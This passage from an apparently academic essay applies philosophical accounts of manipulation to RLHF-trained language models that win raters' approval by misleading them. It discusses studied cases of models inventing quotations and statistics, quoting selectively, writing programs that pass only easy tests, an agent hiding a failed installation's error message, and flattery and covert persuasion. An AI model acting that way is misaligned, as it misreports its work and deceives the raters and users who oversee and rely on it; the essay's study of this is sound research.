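Selective quotation needs separate treatment because everything the rater reads inside the quotation marks is genuine. The closest discussion is in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023), which gives the example of Anna discussing abortion with Bob. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to count them that way. All the arguments she does give are, as far as she can tell, sound.

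Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this out because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave such things out.

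Breakey argues that this can be more worrying than a catchy jingle or an attractive model in an advertisement. When a jingle tempts you, you can step back and think more carefully. Doing so doesn't help Bob, because Anna has already shaped the material he would think with.

The conditions exclude a lot of ordinary arguing, such as when someone with little time gives her best points first and never gets to the objections, or when barristers and salespeople argue for one side, as everybody knows they do. They also exclude leaving out something the other person already knows.

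The Belphin answer, which quoted real fragments of a story to support the wrong option, meets few of these conditions for certain. The obstacle is the condition that the persuader knows of the contrary evidence. The training code had cut the stories short, so the model may never have seen the passages that would have shown its quotations to be irrelevant, and it couldn't have suppressed evidence it hadn't seen. The condition that the persuader believes her claim is not an obstacle, because Breakey includes it to isolate the hard case, and choosing quotations to support a claim one knows to be false would be plain deception.

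It is also unclear what the rater should have expected. The model's text argued for one of two options and the rater had to decide whether it was right, which is a bit like listening to a barrister. The story was also on the screen, but being able to look something up in three minutes isn't the same as knowing it. Breakey answers the charge that people are responsible for their own beliefs by saying that "the interlocuter doesn't know what he doesn't know". Ordinary chatbot users have a stronger complaint than paid raters, since they asked a question and nobody told them to expect one side of the case.

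Williams and colleagues' action-advice chatbot, which learned to leave out the drawbacks of a first cigarette, is a better example of rational manipulation than the Belphin answer. Language models have plenty of information about smoking that an undecided user would find relevant. Lack of space is a poor explanation for the omission, because the drawbacks disappeared as training went on and users who went ahead gave higher ratings. One could still object that everyone already knows cigarettes are harmful.

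### Trickery and mistakes

In most of these cases the rater did reason, but the reasoning went wrong. That suggests a different kind of definition, in which manipulating someone means getting them to adopt something faulty. Claudia Mills describes manipulators as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound". The "green" journals argument closely fits this description, except that Mills also says the manipulator knows the arguments are faulty.

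Robert Noggle published the most influential trickery account in 1996. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should match what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters. A manipulative act is an attempt to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

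This solves the problem with harmless emotional appeals. If you describe starving children vividly so that I feel as sad as I should, you have moved me towards the ideal, so you haven't manipulated me. In Barnhill's example, a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window isn't manipulating passers-by, because a good smell is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie. But someone who bakes cookies before showing a house to buyers is manipulating them, because the smell is a poor reason to buy a house.

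The cookie example also helps explain presentation and flattery, where it matters what raters are being asked. Clear layout is a good reason to think an answer will be easy to use, but a poor reason to think it is correct. Warmth is a good reason for a thumbs-up if the button means "I liked this reply", but not if it means "this was good advice", and users may not know which it means.

Fabricated evidence is the simplest form of trickery, since it gives the rater false beliefs about what the passage contains. Selective quotation, the hidden fallacy and the suppressed error also clearly count as trickery. The program fitted to simple tests, which was a doubtful case before, counts too, because the rater ended up with a false belief whether or not she reasoned well. The control case does not count as trickery, because sound working moves her belief towards the truth.

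Barnhill amends Noggle's account in two ways that might matter here. Barnhill's draft excludes lying, treating it as a separate wrong, while Noggle counts it as manipulation. An invented quotation might then be a lie instead of manipulation, though this makes little practical difference to the rater. Barnhill also requires that the target fall short in a way that typically isn't in her interest, or isn't likely to be in her present situation. Wen and colleagues' readers lost half their pay for a wrong verdict. An annotator on a flat rate loses nothing by approving a wrong answer, but she would still count, because being taken in by bad evidence is typically bad for people.

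Trickery accounts have trouble explaining manipulation by pressure. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone isn't tricking anyone. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) therefore proposes a broader account, in which all ordinary manipulation works by inducing mistakes. The mistake can be adopting a faulty belief or emotion, or acting against your own better judgement. Noggle thinks pressure works in the second way, as when the parent buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is an open question whether this explanation will convince people.

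The models in the test cases don't nag, but the wider account still helps with some of them. A real user of the therapy chatbot might know that he shouldn't take the drug but take it because the chatbot encouraged him, without acquiring any false belief. The unreadable program could similarly lead a tired programmer to approve it even though she thinks she ought to trace the code. If she instead decides, reasonably, that tests are the best use of her ten minutes, her only mistake is the false belief she ends up with. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study kept testing, which suggests that most of them were not simply giving up.

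### Must the influencer see the fault?

Suppose a model gets a sum wrong and the rater doesn't notice, as happened in Wang's experiment. The rater now believes something false because of a faulty argument. If that counts as trickery, every honest mistake that convinces someone is manipulation.

Noggle's 1996 account avoids this by using the influencer's own standards. An influence is manipulative only if it moves someone away from what the influencer takes to be ideal, just as a statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Noggle argues that there may be no objective standard for emotions, since people reasonably disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. He also argues that if the target's standards were the test, an influencer who didn't know them could never tell whether she was manipulating anyone.

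A drawback of Noggle's account is that sincere people with terrible views can't manipulate. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fear isn't acting manipulatively if he thinks the fear is appropriate. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that this gets things backwards, because the more self-centred an influencer is, the harder it becomes to accuse him of manipulation. Werner imagines Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. When Egon influences people for his own benefit, he never moves them away from what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates them. The account can also imply that someone is manipulating when he isn't. A racist headmaster who thinks a pupil should stay ignorant, but helps her learn because that is his professional habit, would be manipulating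 her.

A model trained purely on approval would be like Egon, if it had any view of what is ideal for a rater. It is rewarded when the rater approves, so its ideal rater would be one who approves. It would be very strange if having that ideal cleared the model of manipulation.

Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which the belief or reason only has to *be* faulty. Werner worries about this standard too, because two people who both sincerely and carefully judge that something is ideal could turn out to be manipulator and victim. But Noggle's original doubt about objective standards has little force for most of the test cases. Emotions may have no agreed standard, but there is one for whether a program passes its tests or a quotation appears in a story. Noggle later suggested using the influencer's standard when judging a person's conduct and an objective standard for questions of public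 policy, such as whether doctors should use nudges. Werner objects that this leaves nothing to connect the two uses of the word "manipulation". The division still makes sense for developers, because deciding whether to keep training on a set of ratings is much more like making policy than like blaming someone.

An objective standard needs a further condition to exclude honest mistakes, and Pepp's condition can exclude them here as it did for Tarsney's account. We can't tell from one wrong sum whether the condition is met. We would need to compare how often such errors occur before and after training.

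Even so, it seems to matter whether a model had the information to avoid its error. In the original reading runs, the model had only a fragment of the story, which mostly wasn't enough to work out the right answer. A wrong answer could therefore be a good-faith guess, like that of a student who hasn't read the book and is asked how it ends. But missing information doesn't excuse a quotation that the student or the model invents to support the guess. The model had its fragment, and an invented quotation isn't in it.

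We don't need to decide whether models have beliefs to ask, in the other cases too, whether the model had the information that would have exposed the bad reason. The agent that hid the failed installation did, since the error message appeared in its own run. The therapy chatbot did too, because it gave other users proper advice. For the Belphin quotations, the answer depends on which parts of the story the model saw. For the "green" journals and the wrong programs, nobody knows. But a model can have the information and fail to use it, just as people misread documents in front of them.

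The false positive rate covers only wrong answers, so it misses bad reasons given for correct ones. If a model guesses correctly and supports its guess with an invented quotation, a rater who approves the answer has accepted a bad reason disguised as a good one, but the experiment records her verdict as a success.

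## Is the influence hidden from the raters?

A bad reason passes for a good one only as long as the rater doesn't see what is wrong with it. The covertness account builds its definition on this, and holds that manipulation is influence its target doesn't know about. The best-known version comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. On their definition, a manipulator influences someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert only if it meets both of these conditions:

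- the target is not consciously aware of it;
- the target could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision.

If a man buys popcorn because the cinema foyer smells of it, the influence isn't covert. He may not have noticed the smell, but he would probably think of it if you asked him why he was suddenly hungry.

In *Online Manipulation*, a longer article from the same year, Susser and colleagues explain that manipulation must be hidden but need not exploit or target a person's weaknesses. Exploiting a weakness is usually how an influence is kept hidden, and targeting one person's weaknesses makes it more worrying. They also require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. For a trained model, we can again replace this intention with Pepp's condition that the influence must be hidden partly because hidden influence of this kind wins approval.

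Susser and colleagues give two examples in which the trickery account probably implies the opposite of their verdict. In the first, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends openly tempt you with the finest ones. Susser and colleagues say this isn't manipulation, because you know what your friends are doing and can take it into account. In the second, other friends know you worry about your weight and secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You read the articles and stay sober, as you think you should. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though the decision was a good one.

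### Four things a rater might not know

Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. If a government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that people don't need to know everything that affects them, because they can rely on reasonable assumptions. Most smokers can guess that health officials want to discourage them from smoking. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would drink instead.

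Raters rely on assumptions too, for instance that a quotation comes from the passage and that a log shows what went wrong. But at least four different things can be hidden from a rater:

- that the model is trying to win her approval;
- which features of the output are moving her;
- that the answer is wrong;
- that part of the record is missing.

A paid annotator can easily work out that training rewards a model for approval, since the developer is paying for her ratings. She knows this whether the answer in front of her is good or bad, so we can't use a hidden aim to distinguish the invented statistics from the correct answer with sound working. But a user who confides in a therapy chatbot probably doesn't suspect that earlier thumbs-up clicks have shaped its encouragement.

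The raters' comments suggest that they mostly knew which features had persuaded them. The rater who accepted the invented statistics cited them, and the rater who accepted the Belphin quotations said the quotations were the evidence needed. Strangely, hidden influence is more likely in the control case, where a tidy layout may make a correct answer more convincing without the rater noticing.

In almost every wrong answer that a rater approves, even one containing an honest mistake, the error is hidden from her, since she would normally reject the answer if she saw it. When an AI rater in Wang's experiment accepted a wrong sum, all of the working was on the page, and nothing about the influence was hidden. Hiding an error is therefore different from hiding an influence, and an account that confused the two would count every persuasive mistake as manipulation.

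Susser and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, because planting a false belief is a way of influencing someone covertly. On their account, the invented statistics can be manipulative even though the rater knows they persuaded her, because she doesn't know the model made them up. This verdict seems right, but it depends on the false belief and how the statistics came about, and hardly at all on whether she knew what was influencing her.

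When an agent discards an error message, it hides both the error and the influence on the rater. The deletion changes her verdict, and she can't tell from the log that anything was deleted.

| Case | Is the aim hidden? | Is what moved the rater hidden? | Is the fault hidden? | Is part of the record missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | No | No, going by her comment | Yes | No, the passage was on screen |
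| Selective quotation | No | No, going by her comment | Yes | No, the passage was on screen |
| Hidden fallacy | No | Perhaps, if smooth wording helped | Yes | No |
| Unreadable program | No | Partly: she saw the tangle but not what it concealed | Yes | No |
| Program fitted to simple tests | No | No, she relied on her own tests | Yes | No |
| Suppressed error | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted flattery | Probably | Partly: the warmth is open, the targeting is not | Partly: he may know the plan is harmful | Yes, he can't see what other users are told |
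| Well-presented correct answer (control) | No | Perhaps, if layout helped | There is none | No |

The requirement that the target couldn't *easily* find out is also hard to apply. An invented quotation is the crudest trick but the least covert, because Wen and colleagues' readers could have exposed it by looking for it in the passage. To expose a misleading choice of real quotations, they would have had to read around each one, and to expose the "green" journals fallacy, they needed to know what the term means. What counts as easy also depends on the rater's circumstances, so the same invented quotation might manipulate someone with three minutes but not someone with an hour. This dependence on the rater is awkward if we want to classify answers, but reasonable if we want to know what happened to a particular rater.

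### Manipulation in plain sight

The standard objection is that some manipulation is open. Klenk uses an example from Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. Klenk also borrows a harsher case from Gorin, in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other keeps drinking in front of her and offering her drinks, and openly wants her to relapse.

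Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use such tactics are usually trying to hide them and failing. When the tactic really is open, they argue, it is coercion if the target can't resist. If she can resist but doesn't, she has simply acted on bad reasons, as in the martini case.

This reply is hard to accept in the case of the alcoholic colleague. Nobody has threatened her, so "coercion" hardly fits. And even if she acted on bad reasons, someone may still have manipulated her, since plenty of manipulation works by getting people to do that. The reply also excludes some behaviour that affects ratings. A user may recognise a chatbot's praise as flattery, enjoy it anyway and click thumbs-up. Training will reinforce that flattery even though the covertness account doesn't count it as manipulation.

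Klenk has a further objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices. Suppose two raters read the same invented statistics, and only one happens to look them up. The model has done the same thing to both, but on this account it has manipulated only the rater who didn't check. Klenk thinks that whether someone manipulates should depend on what that person does, not on the target's luck or alertness.

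Requiring manipulation to be hidden also shifts responsibility onto the target. If she can make manipulation disappear by seeing through it, she may seem to have a duty to do so, and to be at fault when she fails. Klenk worries that policymakers would then prefer educating the public to restraining manipulators. Similarly, a developer could respond to misleading answers by telling its annotators to be more careful while continuing to reward those answers.

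One could answer that trying to hide the influence is enough. Klenk thinks Susser and colleagues rule this out by saying that manipulation has succeeded only when the target is unaware. But their longer article has a better answer than Klenk allows, because it separates manipulation, which requires success, from *manipulative practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A practice can still be manipulative if one alert rater sees through it. This distinction suits trained models well, since developers care less about one rater's verdict than about how a kind of answer affects raters in general.

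The distinction doesn't help with open flattery or the alcoholic colleague, where nobody is hiding anything. Klenk's own account covers those cases, but Klenk accepts that, on this account, coercion may be a form of manipulation. The covertness account has the advantage of separating the two cleanly, because coercion is open.

### When only the intention is hidden

Other philosophers hold that manipulative influence can be open as long as the intention behind it is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two of them, Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield. Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones. Whitfield holds that manipulation requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. Both accounts fit the case of Iago, because Othello knows that Iago is influencing him but takes him for a friend.

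The encyclopedia objects that a teenager who nags for a phone is open about wanting one, and that people who use guilt often make their aims obvious. Plausible deniability doesn't seem necessary either, since nagging works without it.

These versions are too broad for models. The apparent aim of an answer is to answer the question. If the model's function is to win approval, its real aim differs from the apparent one in every answer it gives, so Belohrad's version would count even the correct answer to the sevens problem as manipulation. Whitfield's requirement of deniability is also very easy for a model to meet, because almost any false statement it makes could pass for an honest error. An employee who submitted invented statistics would have to explain them, but people expect language models to make things up occasionally, so invented statistics from a model are little evidence of why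 it included them.

### Do people know what moved them?

The claim that raters knew what had persuaded them rests on their own comments, and psychologists have long doubted such reports. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. They described differences between the stockings instead.

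*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a related experiment using the kind of task annotators do. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better response in each. For half of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a new page that was supposed to show only the response they had picked. Four times per person, the page instead showed the *other* response, under a heading saying they had selected it.

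Participants did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had picked an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer in its place, which says that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon "and the sun". The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

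The result is less dramatic than it sounds. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, so many of their choices were probably close to random and easy to forget. They also couldn't see the two responses side by side once they had chosen. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Forty per cent showed some awareness that something was off, and nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Sometimes a person's explanation fitted the response they had originally picked, which suggests they remembered their real choice.

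More importantly, the experiment tests whether people notice that someone has switched their choice, not whether they notice what influenced it. A rater could miss a swap and still have known why she preferred the answer she chose. The study does show that people can write a fluent, sincere explanation for a choice they never made, which makes the raters' comments in Wen and colleagues' study weaker evidence of what influenced them. The invented statistics may have persuaded the rater who cited them, or the confident tone may have persuaded her and the statistics were just the obvious thing to mention.

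Some AI raters accept false claims about which response they chose. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. However, the models could still see their earlier answers. When those answers gave only the choice, without reasons, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still objected almost every time. Social pressure was much more effective. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other response was much better, the typical model switched about 91 per cent of the time.

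Wu also trained reward models on data with some preference labels randomly reversed. Wu had to reverse between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, to halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Reversing 10 per cent lowered the smaller model's accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 points, which a developer could easily overlook. Random reversals are a poor model of hidden influence, though, because an influence that pushes many raters the same way doesn't cancel out as random errors do.

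### A hidden aim, tested for eight weeks

If manipulation is dangerous because the influence is hidden, we might expect hidden influence to work better than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared the two in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot they had built, first for four weeks to get used to it and then for another eight. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

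The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point change was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a broader measure combining three questions showed a small effect.

People in the covert group moved less partly because they had fewer chances to hear the arguments. Four in ten never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But even those who heard the arguments moved far less than people in the open conversation. The covert remarks about basic income were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

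People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations), and less willing to recommend it. People in the open conversation were far more likely to say so (by 1.55 standard deviations), but this awareness did not stop the conversation from influencing them. That is consistent with the account of Susser and colleagues, who accept that open influence can be powerful and deny only that it is manipulation.

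Opinions on policy are an imperfect guide to ratings. The chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas a rater always reads the answer she is rating. Voters may already have a view on basic income, while a rater usually has none about a new answer, and her verdict counts immediately even if she would change her mind the next day. The chatbot's instructions were also deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained it to persuade. On the other hand, a rater's job is to look for faults, which should put her more on guard than someone planning a holiday. The experiment also hid the chatbot's aim, but anyone could read its arguments.

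*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post by Nonalgorithmic, describes an experiment that comes closer to rating. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the emotional decisions, 86.5 per cent of people called one of these advisers helpful, compared with 87.2 per cent for the neutral one, so a developer who collected only helpfulness ratings could hardly have told the two apart.

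In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative than did people who heard the case against it. In both experiments the researchers had told the models to mislead, so neither shows that training would produce such behaviour. But they do show that raters may fail to notice it, and may even give higher ratings to a model that misleads them.

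One result from Velez and colleagues bears directly on training. They took 437 messages that the covert chatbot had answered with a mention of basic income, and generated a new reply to each under the openly persuasive instructions. A reward model scored the covert reply higher in 67 per cent of the pairs. The open replies may have scored lower because they strayed from the question rather than because they were open about their aim. Either way, if a model had something to promote, this reward would favour promoting it unobtrusively.

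### How to measure what raters don't notice

Nobody seems to have measured covertness directly in a rating study, but starting wouldn't be very hard. Researchers could take a set of wrong answers and make a second version of each that differs in one feature, such as whether it contains statistics. Different raters would judge each version. Suppose they approve 60 per cent of the answers with statistics and 40 per cent of those without, so the statistics add 20 percentage points. The researchers then ask the raters who saw the statistics whether they would have approved the answers without them. If the replies imply a drop of only 5 points, the other 15 are influence that the raters didn't recognise.

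The researchers could also test whether raters can easily become aware of the influence. They could give another group the same answers, ask them to work out what is swaying them, and see how close their estimates come to 20. Running both tests on answers from before and after training would show whether training had made the influence harder to recognise, which we need to know to apply Pepp's condition.

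Other kinds of hiddenness need other measures. The false positive rate already measures how often an error escapes notice. Questioning the rater is little use when part of the record is missing, so researchers would have to compare her verdict with that of someone who saw the complete log. To study a hidden aim, they could ask whether the answer seemed meant to persuade, as Velez and colleagues did. They would need a control group, because some people will say yes about any chatbot.

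Asking raters whether an answer was trying to persuade them may change how they rate. A rater who has just been asked this will probably look for persuasion in the next answer, which a normal rater might not do. Asking raters to explain their verdicts is also risky. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people who had unknowingly defended a face they hadn't chosen went on to prefer it in later choices. Explaining a verdict might similarly strengthen it, or lead the rater to base it on whichever feature is easiest to describe.

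Researchers could limit the damage by recording each verdict before asking anything, and by questioning each rater only once, about the last answer. They could also leave some raters unquestioned for comparison. But this design yields only one usable reply per person. A study the size of Wen and colleagues' would produce 35 replies for the reading task and 10 for the programming task, far too few to detect a gap of 15 points.

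## Do these models exploit their raters' biases?

A rater can know what is swaying her and still give in to it. Even open flattery works through a weakness if a user treats his pleasure in the reply as evidence that its advice is good. On the exploitation account, such flattery is manipulation because it works through that weakness.

### Playing on a weakness

The philosopher Joel Rudinow gave an early version of the account in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first counted deception, pressure and playing on a supposed weakness as ways of manipulating someone. He then argued that pressure is manipulative only when it is directed at a supposed weakness that would leave the target unable to resist. Manipulative pressure was therefore a way of playing on a weakness, so his final definition mentions only deception and "playing upon a supposed weakness". The exploitation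 account keeps the part about weakness. "Supposed" refers to what the manipulator believes about the target, and for a trained model Pepp's condition can again replace that belief.

In later accounts the weakness has a smaller role. For Susser and co-authors, exploiting a weakness is the usual way to keep an influence hidden, and Cohen counts it as one feature among several. It is also hard to say what a weakness is. Many nudges use heuristics (mental shortcuts) and biases, and philosophers haven't agreed on which of these mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does, an example the encyclopedia credits to the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, trigger a shortcut but are harmless. This suggests that triggering a shortcut is manipulative only if it leads the person's judgement astray.

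For raters, we can turn this into a test with three conditions:

- the answer wins approval because of a weakness in how the rater judges;
- a rater without that weakness, but with the same time, tools and information, would not have approved it;
- answers like it became more common in training because they win approval in this way.

The second condition matters when approval has more than one cause. A rater may be impressed by an answer's confident tone and also follow its proof. If the proof alone would have convinced her, her approval didn't depend on her weakness for a confident tone.

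### How training finds a weakness

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes a case of selection without intent. Software can show visitors different versions of a website and automatically keep the one that works best. That version may contain a "dark pattern", such as a cancellation process so tiresome that customers give up. The owner wanted sales and may never have thought about how the design produced them.

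RLHF selects among answers in a similar way, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this can magnify a bias. They treat training as a process that makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here ∝ means "in proportion to", and β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model.

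Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in 20 per cent of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Suppose also that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60 per cent of the time. By the Bradley–Terry rule, the reward for agreeing is higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41. If the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees or corrects, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 for each unit of β.

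| β | Answers that agree with the false belief (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20 |
| 1 | 27 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 94 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a mild preference among raters can lead a model to agree almost every time, even though nobody wanted it to flatter anyone. But training can only select from what the model already does, so in this idealised process a model that never agreed with the false belief would not start to. Real rewards also vary from answer to answer, so a few cases in which raters strongly reject agreement can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer it.

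Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As the theory predicts, picking the best-scoring reply from increasingly large sets made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

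### What raters overvalue

A reward model can favour agreement because of its own errors, so these figures don't show that people have the same bias. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied people directly. At least 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons between medical answers from 13 language models. They also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness.

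Elhassan and colleagues tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices in 5,168 comparisons with complete data. On a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, differences in length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588, and differences in accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. All the features together scored 0.731, so the two groups must overlap a good deal in what they predict.

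Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but in medicine completeness also affects safety, because leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous. The same clinician gave both the preference and the scores, so a good overall impression may have raised all of them.

The clinicians scored the answer they preferred no higher than its rival on harmlessness in 46 per cent of comparisons, and no higher on accuracy in 39 per cent. Most of these were ties, and the preferred answer scored lower in only 4 and 2 per cent of comparisons. When two answers are equally safe, it is reasonable to choose the clearer one. The study is better evidence that a preference carries limited information about safety than that clinicians misjudge safety.

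Answer length gives more reason to suspect that the models exploit a bias. Preferred answers were systematically longer, and long answers failed on harmlessness about twice as often as short ones (50 per cent against 23). But difficult cases may both call for longer answers and produce more failures, and the study can't separate this explanation from exploitation of a bias.

A study of lawyers is more encouraging about experts' preferences. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce work at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Single comparisons by practising lawyers matched the intended order only about two thirds of the time, but rankings built from many comparisons matched it closely, with an average correlation of 0.91. However, nobody had trained the model to win these lawyers' approval. Preferences may follow quality less closely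 when a model has been trained to produce answers that raters like.

Ordinary users are probably less careful than either group. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that users may favour answers that are longer, more confident, more conversational or full of emojis, and that some may vote without reading both answers. These risks are plausible, but the paper does not measure them.

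Biases are easier to isolate in reward models, because researchers can change one feature of an answer and score it again. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way, four recent and one older. To test for a bias towards confidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models preferred the one without the hedge. Hedging a correct answer also made the reward models less likely to prefer it to a wrong one, which lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent.

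Fein and colleagues then tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user, using only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured that answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

The results for length show that a bias can change direction. For school-level maths problems, the researchers paired a wrong answer with either a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) or a padded version of it (about 480 words). The older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length, chose it less often. A model trained on the newer models' scores might learn to be too brief, even if human raters prefer longer answers.

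Earlier work had identified confidence and agreement as problems. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Tom Hosking and co-authors for the finding that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. In the same year, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they also analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues add that this remained true after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. This is more direct evidence of a human bias than reward model scores, though such controls may miss something the raters noticed.

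### Bias and limit

Bias leads a rater to give the wrong weight to what she sees, whereas a limit is a lack of something she needs, such as time, a source, or a way to run a check. Either can lead her to approve a wrong answer, but more time or better tools help only with the limit. A rater who takes a confident tone as a sign of accuracy may still do so after spending an hour on the answer.

Shapira and colleagues' explanations of why raters prefer agreement illustrate the difference between bias and lack of knowledge. A rater may favour the supportive answer because it spares the user embarrassment, even though she knows the user is wrong. That is a bias if she is supposed to be judging accuracy. Or she may share the user's misconception, in which case she lacks knowledge but may be weighing what she does know sensibly. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that models become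 more sycophantic when the same person asks the question and rates the answers, because that person's misconception then affects both the question and the ratings.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the reward model in the original reading runs never saw the story. Without the story, even an ideal judge couldn't have recognised an invented quotation, so this was a limit on the reward model's information rather than a bias. The rise in reward during those runs is therefore no evidence that the trained model had learned to exploit a bias. Wen and co-authors' defence, that limited information is part of a realistic human evaluation, also describes a limit.

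But a small bias can become decisive when a judge is limited in what she can check. A judge who slightly prefers polished arguments will usually still choose the correct one if she can check it against the story. If she can't, polish may be the only difference she has to go on. The corrected run fits this explanation. Once its reward model could read the story, training made the answers much more accurate, even though the model presumably still had preferences about style. The other changes may also have helped.

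The raters had the story on the screen but only three minutes to use it. The time limit explains why they didn't find an error, but not why they approved the answer when they could have said they were unsure. Wen and colleagues report that after the model was trained, raters gave more wrong answers the highest confidence rating, 100 per cent. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75 per cent. Such confidence after so little checking suggests that some raters gave the arguments too much weight. It doesn't prove this, because the ratings aren't real probabilities and the payments gave raters no reason to be cautious.

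Training can also turn a sensible shortcut into a weakness. Klenk points out that relying on a shortcut is rational as long as its cue correlates with what one wants to know. In ordinary writing, exact figures may be a fair sign that the author has looked something up. But if training rewards exact figures whether or not they are true, they are no longer a sign of research. A rater who still trusts them is as reasonable as before, but her habit now leads her to approve made-up figures.

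### Applying the test

The table sets out the possible bias and the limit in each test case. The last column applies all three conditions.

| Case | What the rater may misjudge | What the rater lacks | Does it exploit a bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | How much precise figures prove | Time to search the passage | Perhaps |
| Selective quotation | How much a relevant-sounding quotation proves | Time to read around it | Perhaps |
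| Hidden fallacy | Whether smoothly linked sentences follow from one another | Knowledge of what "green" open access means | Perhaps |
| Unreadable program | Probably nothing | Time to trace the code | Probably not |
| Program fitted to simple tests | How much a few easy tests prove | The right results for harder inputs | Partly |
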